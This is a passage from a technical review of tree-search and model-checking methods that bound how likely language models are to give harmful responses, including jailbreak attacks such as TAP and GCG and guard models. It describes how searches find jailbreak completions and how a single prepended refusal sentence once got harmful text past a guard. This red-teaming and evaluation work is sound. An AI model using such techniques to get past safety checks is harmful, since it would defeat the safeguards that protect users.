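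Lin and colleagues reported at MLSys that the decoding rule mattered more than ε, with discoveries rising about fourfold under top-k. They explain that where the model is almost certain to refuse, top-p may leave only the opening of a refusal, while top-k keeps k tokens however unlikely most of them are. For 30 of the 128 prompts, Boa found harm under other rules but not under the default. They suspect that safety training has fitted the models too closely to their default settings.

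The 2025 version used this pattern to speed up the search by running Boa with strict truncation first and carrying any witness over to looser rules. Under top-k with k = 10 and k = 20, this found twice as many witnesses within 100 seconds. An appendix tries to prove that a response that reaches the threshold under a strict rule must also reach it under a looser one, but the inequality it proves is the reverse of the one it needs. The response is at most as likely under the looser rule, because the probability is shared among more tokens. On the toy tree, the harmful answer after "Sure" has a probability of 0.0306 under top-k with k = 2 and 0.03 without truncation, so it would reach a fixed threshold of 0.0305 only under the strict rule. With Boa's relative threshold, θ(n) changes too, so the response may or may not qualify. Recomputing each witness's probability under the looser rule would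 fix this and takes little compute.

Lin and colleagues also used Boa to measure how well other researchers' attacks work. These attacks rewrite a prompt to get around a model's safety training, and researchers usually score them on one greedy response. For 128 prompts rewritten by a combination of two attacks, AdvPrefix and GCG, greedy decoding on Llama 3.1 gave harmful responses to 32, while Boa found harmful responses to 50. For prompts from another attack, TAP, on Qwen 3, the numbers were 17 and 60. Scoring only the greedy response can therefore miss many successful attacks. But these results don't isolate the harm score's contribution, because repeated sampling alone also finds far more harm than greedy decoding.

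### How many searches finished

A search that finds no witness has either run out of time or emptied its queue. Lin and colleagues report the share of timeouts for two models, and the number of emptied queues follows by subtraction:

| | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Llama 3.1 (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 128 | 128 |
| Witness found | 31 (24.22%) | 17 (13.28%) |
| Timed out | 89 (69.53%) | 53 (41.41%) |
| Queue emptied (calculated) | 8 (6.25%) | 58 (45.31%) |

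The subtraction is valid only if the percentages are shares of all 128 prompts. They appear to be, because every reported percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 128. If the timeout rates were shares of only the prompts without a witness, the 8-billion-parameter model would have had 67.4 timeouts, which isn't a whole number. Lin and colleagues describe these two rates as the range across models, but the range can't include Vicuna, because Boa found witnesses for 122 prompts on that model and at most six could have timed out.

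The larger model's tree was much smaller. The larger model averaged about 1.77 candidate tokens at each step and about 12 tokens per refusal, compared with about 2.33 candidates and 23 tokens for the smaller model. If every node had the average number of candidates, the larger model would have about 950 paths of 12 tokens, and the smaller one would have about 280 million paths of 23 tokens. In ten minutes, Boa reached a depth of about 17 tokens in the larger model's tree and about 23 in the smaller model's.

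A relative threshold also removes the limit of L/τ passes that makes searching with a fixed threshold practical. Fewer than 1/θ(n) prefixes of length n can pass the likelihood test, but θ(n) falls as n grows, so this limit rises with length. With the estimates above, up to about 90 million prefixes could pass at 50 tokens, whereas the limit would be 10,000 at any length with a fixed τ of 10⁻⁴.

### Responses that the likelihood test cuts too early

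Lin and colleagues say that, with enough time, the algorithm would explore every response within the likelihood budget. This would be true if the threshold τ were fixed, because a prefix below τ can never lead to a completion above it. But when the threshold falls with length, a prefix that is too unlikely at its current length can still lead to a longer response that qualifies.

Suppose the threshold is 10⁻⁵ at token 3 and 10⁻¹² at token 50, and consider one harmful response of 50 tokens:

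| | At token 3 | At token 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold θ(n) | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹² |
| Reach probability of the response | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Result of the test | fails | would pass |

The formal definition compares a response's probability with the threshold for its full length. This response is a thousand times as likely as it needs to be, so the correct answer is Sat. But Boa tests each prefix against the threshold for the prefix's own length, and it discards this one at token 3. The trial continuations apply the same test, so they can't reach this response either. The ten random samples at the start are tested only at the end, so they could return the response, but the chance that one of them produces it is about one in 100 million. If the model has no other qualifying harmful completion, Boa eventually empties its queue and returns a false negative.

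The response in the example needs an unlikely start followed by fairly predictable text. From token 4 to token 50, its tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.86, while the threshold falls at a rate that corresponds to 0.71. Yang and colleagues give some reason to expect such responses. Besides the usual fall in the branching factor, they found that a short opening in the style of an instruction-trained model quickly narrows what a base model writes next. But they could also make a model's text less predictable again by inserting unexpected context, so an unlikely start doesn't always lead to predictable text.

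In their experiments, Nazeri and colleagues found harmful responses with an unlikely start. They followed when one model chose a token that was always improbable but consistently among its ten most likely choices.

The flaw affects the part of the tree that Boa most needs to search. Lin and colleagues observe that aligned models concentrate refusals in high-probability paths, so a search for jailbreaks must try unlikely tokens, especially in the first few steps. θ(n) is highest at those steps. Top-k decoding is more affected than top-p because it keeps tokens of any probability, including some that fail the test immediately.

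The repair is to compare each prefix with the lowest threshold that any permitted completion of it could face. For a prefix of n tokens and a length cap of L tokens, that is

θ_min(n) = the smallest of θ(n), θ(n + 1), …, θ(L)

A search may discard a prefix s only if μ(s) < θ_min(n). Any completion c of s then has μ(c) ≤ μ(s) < θ_min(n), so c is below the threshold for its own length. The minimum must cover every remaining length, not just the last, because θ(n) can rise with n, as it does when varied responses end early and the longer ones mostly share an opening.

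In the example, with L = 50 and a threshold that falls steadily, the repaired search would compare the three-token prefix with 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁵. It would keep the prefix, but it might also have to keep nearly 10¹² others. In effect, the repair fixes the relative threshold at its lowest value. With L = 200 and the earlier estimate of τ = 1.5 × 10⁻²⁰, the limit of L/τ is about 10²² passes. At BEAVER's speed of 240 passes per second, even 1% of that would take about 18 billion years.

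Short responses take less time to search. With a cap of 23 tokens, the same estimates give a lowest threshold of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and at most 15 million passes, which would take less than 18 hours at that speed. But the guarantee would cover only what the model can write in 23 tokens.

Translation researchers had already dealt with a similar problem. Stahlberg and Byrne searched with length-adjusted scores by using a separate threshold for each length. Each threshold started at the total score a translation of that length would need to match the average score of the translation beam search had found. Meister and colleagues instead replaced length-adjusted scores with approximations that only fall as the text grows, so that beam search could prune safely.

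It is unclear whether the flaw caused any wrong answers among the 8 and 58 prompts with emptied queues. This could be checked with witnesses from a search at ε = 10⁻⁸. If the search at ε = 10⁻⁴ emptied its queue on a prompt, but a witness for the same prompt reaches the 10⁻⁴ threshold at its full length, then the negative answer was false.

Boa's implementation of top-p decoding leaves a smaller gap. To avoid sorting the whole vocabulary, Boa considers only the 512 most likely tokens at each step. Lin and colleagues expect these to include every token that top-p keeps at the usual settings, but Boa would miss branches wherever top-p keeps more than 512.

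### What Unsat means

The introduction to the current paper defines Unsat as the answer that "no such jailbreak response exists", but the formal section says that Unsat "does not guarantee non-existence globally". The two statements can be reconciled if "globally" includes responses below the threshold, which Boa is not guaranteed to find. A later passage supports this reading by describing an empty queue as a guarantee within the likelihood budget. But the early cuts undermine even that narrower guarantee, so the formal section's statement is the accurate one.

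The pseudocode returns the same empty result when the queue empties and when the search times out, so anyone using it as printed would also need to record why the search stopped. In one of the paper's figures, an unsuccessful search on Llama 3.1 spreads its effort evenly over the tree. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is robust for that prompt. An even spread shows only that the score did not steer the search toward any branch, and by itself it is not evidence about the branches that the search did not reach.

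On their conference poster, Lin and colleagues call Boa a falsification tool and state that "failure gives coverage, not safety". They also describe latent adversarial training, a defence that disturbs a model's internal activations during training, as genuinely robust across the generation tree. The evidence is that Boa found no harm under the default decoding rule and harm for three of the 128 prompts under top-k with k = 5. This is a good result compared with the undefended models. To establish robustness across the tree, every search that found no harm would have had to close with valid discards.

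### Ranking branches by the model's activations

Nazeri and colleagues avoid false negatives because their program only adds up the harm it finds and never gives a negative answer.

For each prompt, they get 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses from a model without safety restrictions. They feed these to the model under test and take the average difference in its internal activations between the two sets, which gives a direction from harmless towards harmful responses. The search uses this direction only to rank prefixes and leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, whereas Angell and colleagues used a similar direction to change what the model generates.

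The program scores a prefix s as follows:

f(s) = (b / length of s + sum over layers of the similarity to the harmful direction) × μ(s)

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the direction and the activations at that layer, so it runs from −1 to 1. The constant b gives short prefixes a bonus, which lets the program explore openings that don't look harmful yet. Multiplying by μ(s) steers the search towards branches that could add more to the bound.

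The program spends half its budget expanding the prefix with the highest score. When the judge labels a new prefix harmful, the program adds its reach probability to the total and stops expanding that prefix. It spends the other half extending the most promising prefixes, repeatedly adding the most likely next token to each until the text becomes harmful or reaches 128 tokens.

The total is a valid lower bound on H if the harm is an irreversible violation, meaning that every continuation of a harmful prefix is also harmful. Since the program doesn't expand harmful prefixes, it never counts the same completion under two of them. The pseudocode for the second half doesn't remove a branch after counting it, but an implementation needs to, or it would add the same probability twice. A misleading direction lowers the bound but can't make it false, and the bound never falls as the budget grows.

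In six of the seven experiments, the judge counted a response as harmful if it contained any word on a list. This kind of harm is irreversible because later text can't remove a word. The word list is also a crude measure. For a request about robbing a bank, it included "fire" and "tunnel", so a refusal that mentioned a fire alarm would count as harmful.

Each experiment covered ten settings, pairing five temperatures with top-k at k = 10 and k = 20. Sampling found no harm in most settings, where the search's lower bounds ranged from zero to 1.34 × 10⁻⁶. The highest bound came from Llama-3.2-3B at temperature 0.4, and the smallest above zero was about 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰. For Phi-4 at temperature 0.2, neither sampling nor the search found any harm.

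The upper bounds in the comparison imply that the 1,000-token budget was enough to sample only about 11 to 95 responses, depending on their length. With so few, sampling is likely to find no harmful responses even when one in a hundred is harmful.

When sampling did find harm, its lower bounds were far higher than the search's. This happened in two of the three experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. At temperature 1.0, the results were:

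| Request and decoding | Harmful share of samples | Lower bound from sampling (95% interval) | Lower bound from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank robbery, k = 10 | 0.086 | 0.024 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Bank robbery, k = 20 | 0.025 | 0.00063 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Wi-Fi hacking, k = 10 | 0.047 | 0.0058 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Wi-Fi hacking, k = 20 | 0.1 | 0.027 | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The search's bounds are certain, unlike the sampling bounds, but they are about 80,000 to 50 trillion times lower. A likely reason is that the harm is spread over a great many wordings, and the search counts only the few it reaches.

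No result of this search can certify a model as safe, because that requires an upper bound on H and the search gives only a lower bound. Nazeri and colleagues nevertheless present their work as a step towards safety certification. A high lower bound would prove that the model is unsafe. A lower bound of zero carries no information, because it holds for every model, including one that always answers harmfully. The upper bounds in the paper come entirely from sampling, with its usual chance of error.

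The program could also add up the probabilities of the harmless completions it finishes and subtract the total from 1, as BEAVER does. This would give a valid upper bound on the probability of harm, but the bound would be close to 1 because a search guided toward harm uses little of its compute on the harmless responses that make up most of the probability.

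## What can be concluded from a tree that keeps only the likeliest tokens?

Some programs shrink the output tree before they analyse it. They keep only a few of the most likely tokens at each step, so that the tree is small enough to examine in full. They can then calculate exactly how often the remaining tree leads to harm. The calculation comes from probabilistic model checking, a branch of computer science concerned with how likely a system is to go wrong.

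### Probabilistic model checking

A model checker needs a list of the states a system can be in and the probability of moving from each state to each of the others. If these probabilities depend only on the current state, the system is called a Markov chain. The user marks some states as bad, and the checker calculates the probability of ever reaching one of them.

Suppose that each day a machine breaks with probability 0.01, its owner retires it with probability 0.04, and otherwise it runs for another day. The probability x that it ever breaks satisfies x = 0.01 + 0.95x, so x is 0.2. A larger system has one such equation for each state. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the method back to the 1980s. Engineers have used it to check airbag designs against safety standards, and to analyse the Bluetooth protocol with models of more than 10¹⁰ states.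 A checker can handle models that large when they have a regular structure it can exploit.

A language model becomes a Markov chain if each state is the whole prefix written so far. The chain never returns to an earlier state, so the checker can work backwards from the leaves in one pass. It gives each harmful completion the value 1 and each harmless one the value 0. The value of a prefix is then the average of its children's values, weighted by their next-token probabilities. On the toy tree, "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well" get the values 0.0067, 0.375 and 0.8, and the root gets

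0.90 × 0.0067 + 0.08 × 0.375 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.052

This is the harm mass H, which also equals the sum of the harmful leaves' probabilities. Model checking therefore makes the calculation precise but doesn't shrink the tree, because no two prefixes share a state. Shrinking the tree requires dropping tokens.

### LLMChecker

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMChecker, a program that builds such a tree using two settings, α and k. At each prefix, it takes tokens from most to least likely until their probabilities add up to at least α or it has k tokens. The probability of all the other tokens goes to a single end state that stands for unexplored text. The kept tokens retain their original probabilities, whereas top-p and top-k decoding would rescale them.

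Across 153 prompts, the three most likely tokens held more than 90% of the probability on average for Google's Gemma models. Gross and colleagues then used LLMChecker to analyse how several models continue four short openings. For "The player won because", they calculated how likely the next five tokens were to lean towards male or female terms, with α = 0.8 and k = 15. For Mistral-7B, the probability was 0.0365 for male terms and 0.0030 for female terms. The tree had about 255,000 states, and the male query alone took more than 13 hours.

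Gross and colleagues explain that BERT and Gemma-7B scored zero for both male and female terms because neither model produced useful output for that opening. The equal scores are therefore not evidence of balance.

The results also depend on how many tokens the program keeps at each step. For two tokens of text from Gemma-2B with α = 0.9, the probability of male terms was 0.004 when LLMChecker kept at most nine tokens per step. It rose to 0.005 when the limit was 32,000, which made the tree 19 times larger. Raising the limit cannot lower this probability, because every path in the smaller tree remains in the larger one with the same probability.

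### Bounded continuation analysis

Kapoor and colleagues apply the same method to harm and call it bounded continuation analysis. They built a tree for each of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench on four open models, with α = 0.99, k = 2 and a depth of L = 8 tokens. Such a tree has at most 2⁸ = 256 leaves and takes at most 255 forward passes. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged the text at each leaf, and the program added up the probabilities of the leaves judged harmful.

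The table gives this total for the original requests and the highest total from any of 18 jailbreak templates. The last column compares the totals with sampling.

| Model | Greedy attack success | Harm mass in the tree | Highest with a template | Rank correlation with sampled harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.906 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.907 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 0.782 | 0.61 |
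| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 0.144 | 0.53 |

The harm mass in Mistral's trees is about a hundred times that in Llama's.

To compute the correlations, Kapoor and colleagues combined 30 of the requests with the 18 templates into 540 prompts per model, sampled 100 responses to each prompt, and had a different judge label them. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the tree and the samples put the prompts in the same order, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. The observed values are high enough to be useful, since picking the template with the highest harm mass for each request, instead of one at random, raised the share of harmful responses by a factor of 2.6 to 7.4. Building the tree takes about as many forward passes as generating one 255-token response, although the judge may have to read 256 short texts instead of one long one.

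Kapoor and colleagues also argue that their measure distinguishes between models when sampling cannot. With the templates, sampling reached a 100% success rate on three of the four models. But this rate counts a request as a success if any template produces a harmful response, so with 18 templates and 100 samples each, one harmful response in 1,800 is enough. The share of harmful samples would probably have distinguished between the models too.

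### How much probability the tree keeps

If the limit k never takes effect, the kept tokens hold at least α of the probability at every step. After L steps, the tree then holds at least α^L of the total. This minimum falls quickly with length:

| Analysis | α | L | Minimum kept, if k never takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMChecker, gender | 0.8 | 5 | 0.33 |
| LLMChecker, copied text | 0.9 | 5 | 0.59 |
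| LLMChecker, reading quality | 0.6 | 10 | 0.006 |
| Bounded continuation analysis | 0.99 | 8 | 0.92 |
| The same at 200 tokens | 0.99 | 200 | 0.13 |

Keeping 92% of the probability over 200 tokens would require an α of about 0.9996. At that length, a tree with two branches at every step would have about 10⁶⁰ leaves.

If k does take effect, there is no such minimum. Suppose the two most likely tokens hold 0.839 of the probability at every step, as in the four-token example from Hydari and Iqbal. A tree with k = 2 then keeps only 0.839⁸, or about 25%, of the probability after eight tokens.

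Models trained to follow instructions are usually more predictable than that, but even the low branching factor of 1.2 that Yang and colleagues report does not guarantee that two tokens are enough. A distribution of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02 has about this branching factor, but its top two tokens hold 0.98, less than the required 0.99. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum fails when k takes effect, but they do not report how much probability their trees kept.

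In the toy tree, with α = 0.99 and k = 2, the program keeps "Sorry" and "Sure" and drops "Well". After "Sorry", it keeps the plain refusal and the harmful turn, and drops the harmless turn. After "Sure", it keeps both answers. The tree holds 0.976 of the probability, just under the 0.99² = 0.980 that α alone would guarantee. Its harm mass is 0.036, but the model's true harm mass is 0.052. The missing 0.016 is in the harmful answers under "Well". If the program adds the discarded 0.024 to the tree's harm mass, as BEAVER does with its unresolved mass, it gets an upper bound of 0.060, and the true value lies between 0.036 and 0.060.

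*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) proves that the true value always lies within such a range. The exact figure for the truncated tree is therefore only a lower bound for the model. The program can leave a discarded branch out of the upper bound only if it can establish that no continuation of that branch counts, for instance because the text already breaks a rule that every valid output must follow.

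A high result from a truncated tree is therefore informative even when the program discarded a lot. One of LLMChecker's openings came from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Lolita*. In the truncated tree, Gemma-7B had a 0.33 probability of continuing it with text very similar to the original, and the full model's probability must be at least that high. Gemma-2B's result was 0.06, but its tree might have kept only 0.59 of the probability, so the true figure could be as high as 0.47. These numbers alone do not show that the larger model copies more.

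The same calculation supports some of the comparisons between the four models in the harm experiment. Suppose the published figures are averages over the 100 requests and k never took effect. Then Llama's true figure for eight tokens is between 0.002 and 0.079, and Qwen's figures are between 0.004 and 0.081. Mistral's is at least 0.211, so it is the highest, but the order of the other three is unknown. Mistral would still rank above Llama if Llama's trees had discarded up to 0.209 of the probability on average, but if they had discarded more, this comparison would also be uncertain.

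A small k makes it especially risky to conclude that no single likely harmful completion exists. With α = 0.99 and no limit k, each dropped token has a next-token probability of at most 0.01. With k = 2, the third most likely token is dropped even though its probability can be up to one third. A tree without harmful leaves can then miss a harmful completion that the model would give almost a third of the time.

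If the deployed decoder drops exactly the same tokens as the tree, the discarded branches are impossible, so their probability doesn't need to be added back. The program would have to rescale the remaining probabilities as the decoder does. But the results from a tree with k = 2 would then apply only to a product that chooses between two tokens at each step.

### When the tree contains no violations

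Spieker and colleagues state that finding no violations in the truncated tree does not certify that there are none. They studied a small model that lists the steps for manufacturing a part, using a vocabulary of 53 tokens. A valid plan shapes the part, then removes material, then finishes the surface. Their program drops every token with a next-token probability below 0.5% and every path with a total probability below 10⁻⁴.

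For the version of the model trained on a tenth of the data, none of the trees for the 5,880 test parts contained a plan with its steps in the wrong order. But these trees left out 15.5% of the probability on average, so up to 15.5% of randomly sampled plans could still be out of order.

The program can reduce this uncertainty by expanding the discarded branches that hold the most probability. In a sample of 50 parts, five rounds reduced the median discarded probability from 0.163 to 0.120. For the version trained on 1% of the data, it fell only from 0.929 to 0.919, because the probability was spread over too many small branches.

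It is easy to conclude too much when a search finds no examples, even with the theorem at hand. In a second experiment, Spieker and colleagues tested a model that writes molecules in a notation called SMILES. They report that for 110 of 200 prompts "no chemically valid SMILES is ever produced". This is true of the truncated trees, but the model might still write valid molecules along the discarded branches.

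### Judging after eight tokens

Adding back the discarded probability mass corrects for only one of the two ways bounded continuation analysis truncates the tree. The analysis also stops each continuation at eight tokens, which is enough for an apology or an offer to help but rarely for harmful instructions, so the judge has to predict how the response will continue in order to label it.

This forecast can be wrong in both directions. A response may begin with a refusal and turn harmful later, as in the toy tree, or it may begin by complying and then become safe. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can "recover" in this second way even after an attack has made it write an entire compliant opening, and recommends judging responses in full.

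The harm mass of an eight-token tree is therefore a lower bound on the probability that the judge flags the first eight tokens, but not on H, because it counts flagged openings that may lead to harmless responses. It would be a lower bound on H only if every flagged opening were an irreversible violation, which is the condition Nazeri and colleagues use for their bound.

Studies of early detection give some idea of how good such forecasts are. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) detected about half of harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. The classifiers in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reached about 85% to 95% of their full-response performance after reading 30% of a response. Eight tokens are 30% of a 27-token response, but only 4% of a 200-token one. *ForeSight*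 (2026) tries to predict harm even earlier, from the model's internal state after a single token. Its labels come from the finished responses, so the accuracy of its forecasts can be measured. Measuring the accuracy of a judge's labels for eight-token openings would require generating the rest of each response.

### Choosing a result by its score

Kapoor and colleagues also tested the harm mass in TAP, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request, keeping the most promising versions for the next round. TAP normally ranks the versions with a judge that reads the target model's finished responses. Kapoor and colleagues ranked them by the harm mass of their eight-token trees instead, and ran each variant of the attack 120 times per target model. A run succeeded if the judge scored a response 10 out of 10.

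| Target model | Judge guides and chooses | Harm mass guides, judge chooses | Harm mass guides and chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% | 58.3% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64.2% | 73.3% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3% | 38.3% | 17.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.8% | 62.5% | 36.7% |

The harm mass guided the search about as well as the judge did, and better on three of the four models. But when it was also used to choose the final version, success on the DeepSeek model fell from 73.3% to 31.7%. In 50 of the 120 runs, the search had found a successful attack, but the harm mass selected a different version. With PAIR, an attack that refines a single request step by step, success on the same model also fell, from 46.2% to 27.5%.

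The judge does well in the middle column partly because the same judge defines success. If any version in the search has a top score, the judge will choose it. Chance may also explain some of the drop. A prompt that draws harmful responses half the time has a high harm mass, but the one response the judge scores may be a refusal. The score may also favour prompts whose responses start compliantly but contain little of use, which the judge would mark down.

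A score can be good enough to guide a search but not to replace checking the actual outcome. It can make many mistakes and still be a useful guide, as long as the search keeps several candidates and something else checks them at the end. If the final choice also relies on the score, the search selects the highest-scoring candidate, which tends to be one that the score overrates.

The two ways of guiding the search also missed different attacks. On the DeepSeek model, the search guided by harm mass succeeded in 17.5% of the paired runs where the judge-guided search failed, and the reverse happened in 8.3%. At least one of the two succeeded in 81.7% of the paired runs. A tester who had run only the judge-guided search would have found no working attack in more than a third of the runs, but the other search found one in nearly half of those.

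## Can a harm score on unfinished text be a true upper bound?

A search can safely discard a branch for its low harm score only if the score never understates a prefix's danger. Any bound tighter than the reach probability μ(s) must use information about the judge or the model. A program can exactly analyze a judge that only checks for listed words, but for a judge that evaluates meaning, the score usually comes from a model trained on examples, and such models make mistakes.

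### Harm that later text cannot undo

Once a model has given out a private address, nothing it writes afterwards can undo the disclosure. Nazeri and colleagues define such irreversible violations by analogy with formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems. In that field, a robot that hits an obstacle has failed, wherever it goes next.

With a judge of this kind, a search can close a branch as soon as its prefix is harmful. Wadhwa and colleagues call this early evaluation. In their example, a model is asked to list files and responds with a shell command. The judge labels a response harmful if it contains a command that deletes files, a command that changes permissions, or the path of the password file. The model begins its response with the deletion command with probability 0.12 and with the permissions command with probability 0.05.

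At a tolerance of 0.08, BEAVER normally takes eight passes on this example. Three of them follow the deletion command to a finished response with probability 0.09. BEAVER never opens the permissions command, whose probability is below the tolerance. With early evaluation, BEAVER closes both commands immediately and takes five passes. The lower bound on H rises from 0.09 to 0.17, which is enough to prove the prompt risky.

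Closing a branch as harmful determines how much it adds to H, but may not determine whether the branch contains a harmful completion with probability of at least τ. A harmful prefix with probability 0.12 might continue in a thousand ways, each with probability below τ.

A tester can make any consistent judge irreversible by labelling a response harmful if the judge would flag any of its prefixes. Wadhwa and colleagues define their toxicity judge this way. This new judge flags everything the original flags and possibly more, such as a sentence that sounds like an insult until its last few words. An upper bound on harm under the new judge therefore also holds for the original judge, but a lower bound may not.

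For insecure code, Wadhwa and colleagues assume that once code matches one of their rules, it will still match however it continues. If a later line could undo a match, early evaluation would count some acceptable code as harmful. This could make a prompt look riskier than it is, but not safer, because BEAVER counts a response as acceptable only after the judge has accepted it.

### Why a refusal cannot close a branch

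A search can discard a branch as safe only if no later token can make the response harmful. Models sometimes refuse and then comply, so Lin and colleagues keep refusals in Boa's queue.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) presents a guard model, a small language model that reads a chatbot's response as it appears and estimates after each token whether the text is harmful. Of the 478,532 responses in the first stage of its training data, 7% partly refuse and partly comply. Some of the models that wrote these responses had weakened safety training, so 7% isn't an estimate of how often any deployed chatbot does this. But mixed responses can cause errors in a learned score. An attacker could get a harmful response past an earlier version of the guard by adding a single refusal sentence at the start.

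Safe reasoning doesn't guarantee a safe answer either. Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER on the final answers that could follow in cases where a reasoning model had drafted code that passed the judge's security rules. BEAVER proved the answer risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for another.

In the toy tree, a score that treats refusals as safe can make the search miss a harmful completion. Suppose the score is zero for every prefix that starts with "Sorry". At τ = 0.005, two harmful completions are likely enough to count: the answer after "Sure", with probability 0.03, and the harmful turn after the refusal, with probability 0.006. The search discards "Sorry" and so misses the harmful turn. It still finds the answer after "Sure", so it correctly reports that a likely harmful completion exists.

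Now suppose the developer retrains the model so that every answer after "Sure" is harmless, and nothing else changes. The same search then finishes without finding a harmful completion, and its conclusion that no likely one exists is false.

### Exact bounds for simple judges

If the judge looks for phrases on a list, a program can work out when a response no longer has room for any of them. It uses a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads text one character at a time. The state records the longest opening part of a banned phrase that the text ends with. For each state, the program calculates in advance the fewest tokens that could complete a banned phrase. If fewer tokens than that remain before the length cap, M(s) is exactly zero and the search can discard the branch as safe.

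Suppose the list contains one email address, jo@mail.org, which takes at least five tokens to write: "jo", "@", "mail", "." and "org". The cap is 16 tokens, as in BEAVER's privacy task.

| Tokens written so far | Part of the address at the end | Tokens still needed | Tokens left | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | none | 5 | 5 | keep |
| 12 | none | 5 | 4 | discard as safe |
| 12 | "jo@" | 3 | 4 | keep |
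| 14 | "jo" | 4 | 2 | discard as safe |

The program must allow for every way of splitting the address into tokens. If the vocabulary also contained "@mail" as a single token, the address would fit in four tokens, and a program that required five could discard a branch that still had room for it. Longer lists of addresses are manageable, since an automaton for 3,294 addresses of 20 characters each would need at most about 66,000 states.

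The search saves work only near the end of the response. In the example, it has to expand prefixes of up to 11 tokens, but it expands longer ones only if they end with part of the address. This removes about a quarter of the 16 possible lengths. With a cap of 200 tokens, it would remove only about 2%.

An automaton saves much more work when the judge flags a response only if it begins with a banned text. The first character that doesn't match then rules out harm however the response continues, so the search can discard most branches within a few tokens. The near-verbatim search described earlier benefits in the same way.

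These bounds are exact, but they apply only to harms that a list can describe. A list of addresses covers most of what a privacy test must check for, but a list of suspicious words misses harmful advice that uses other words.

### Bounding the model's probabilities

The automaton covers everything the model could write, however unlikely. A limit on the model's own token probabilities would help much more. Suppose a prefix has a reach probability of 0.02 and the model needs at least three more tokens to complete a banned phrase. If a program could prove that each of those tokens has a probability of at most 0.1, whatever text comes before it, then no harmful completion of the prefix could have a probability above 0.02 × 0.1³ = 2 × 10⁻⁵.

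Neural-network verifiers prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a given set. Many use linear relaxations, which enclose each nonlinear function in the network between straight lines and carry the resulting ranges from layer to layer.

A common function called ReLU, for example, returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the input is between −1 and 3, the tightest straight line above the function rises from 0 to 3. At an input of 0, this line gives 0.75, but the true output is 0. The verifier can remove the error by splitting the range at zero and analysing each part separately, which is a form of branch and bound. But each split can double the number of cases, so 100 such functions could require 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

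Small errors in the scores can become large errors in the probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and one always scores 5 below the other, which gives it a probability of 0.007. If the verifier can only bound each score to within 3 of its true value, those bounds allow the lower token to score as much as 1 above the other, and the proven upper bound on its probability rises to 0.73.

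Even with a perfect verifier, the true maximum over all continuations could be close to 1, because some continuations lead right up to the banned phrase and make its next token almost certain. The harm is unlikely because the model rarely writes such passages. To account for that, the program has to weight each continuation by its probability, which the tree search already does.

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Wadhwa and colleagues write that existing verifiers deal with fixed relations between inputs and outputs and can't handle a model that repeatedly makes random choices under a decoding rule. They add that most people consider sound verification infeasible for models of this size. Nazeri and colleagues point to significant progress on simpler networks and note that research on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, has focused on whether small changes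 to the input alter the output.

BEAVER can analyse a model with 70 billion parameters because it only runs the model and reads its output probabilities. A larger model makes each pass slower, but the number of possible responses doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

### What guard models measure

A guard model seems a natural way to score harm that no word list can describe. The meaning of its score depends on how its developers labelled unfinished text during training.

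Lenin and colleagues label every token before the harm begins as safe. In the toy tree, "Sure" would therefore count as safe, although 37.5% of the responses that begin with it are harmful. A guard that learned these labels perfectly would give "Sure" a score of zero. That score is not an upper bound on the harm that could follow, because it only estimates whether the text is already harmful.

Other developers label a prefix by how it might continue. Lenin and colleagues describe how Qwen3Guard-Stream's developers sampled continuations from each prefix and looked for the first prefix whose continuations were mostly unsafe. "Sure" would still count as safe, because fewer than half of its continuations are harmful.

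Guards also miss many finished harmful responses. The table gives the share that two guards never flagged. The Streaming Content Monitor is the guard from *From Judgment to Interference*.

| Guard | Test | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0 | six benchmarks combined | 19.5% |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | HarmBench | 7.0% |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | WildGuardTest | 30.1% |
| Streaming Content Monitor, 0.5 billion parameters | its own test set | 4.8% |
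| Streaming Content Monitor, 1.5 billion | its own test set | 2.0% |
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7 billion | its own test set | 2.8% |

The Streaming Content Monitor had an easier test because its test set comes from the same collection as its training data, and the researchers had removed responses whose overall label disagreed with the labels of their sentences. Some of HaloGuard's recorded errors come from mistakes in the benchmarks, but Lenin and colleagues checked 3,107 errors by an intermediate version and found that two thirds were genuine.

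A classifier can improve overall and still become a worse upper bound. Lenin and colleagues retrained HaloGuard on pairs of safe and harmful responses to the same prompt. On WildGuardTest, this cut false alarms from 14.1% to 4.9% and improved the overall score, but the share of missed harm rose slightly, from 28.7% to 30.1%. A false alarm only slows the search, while a miss can lead it to conclude wrongly that no likely harmful completion exists.

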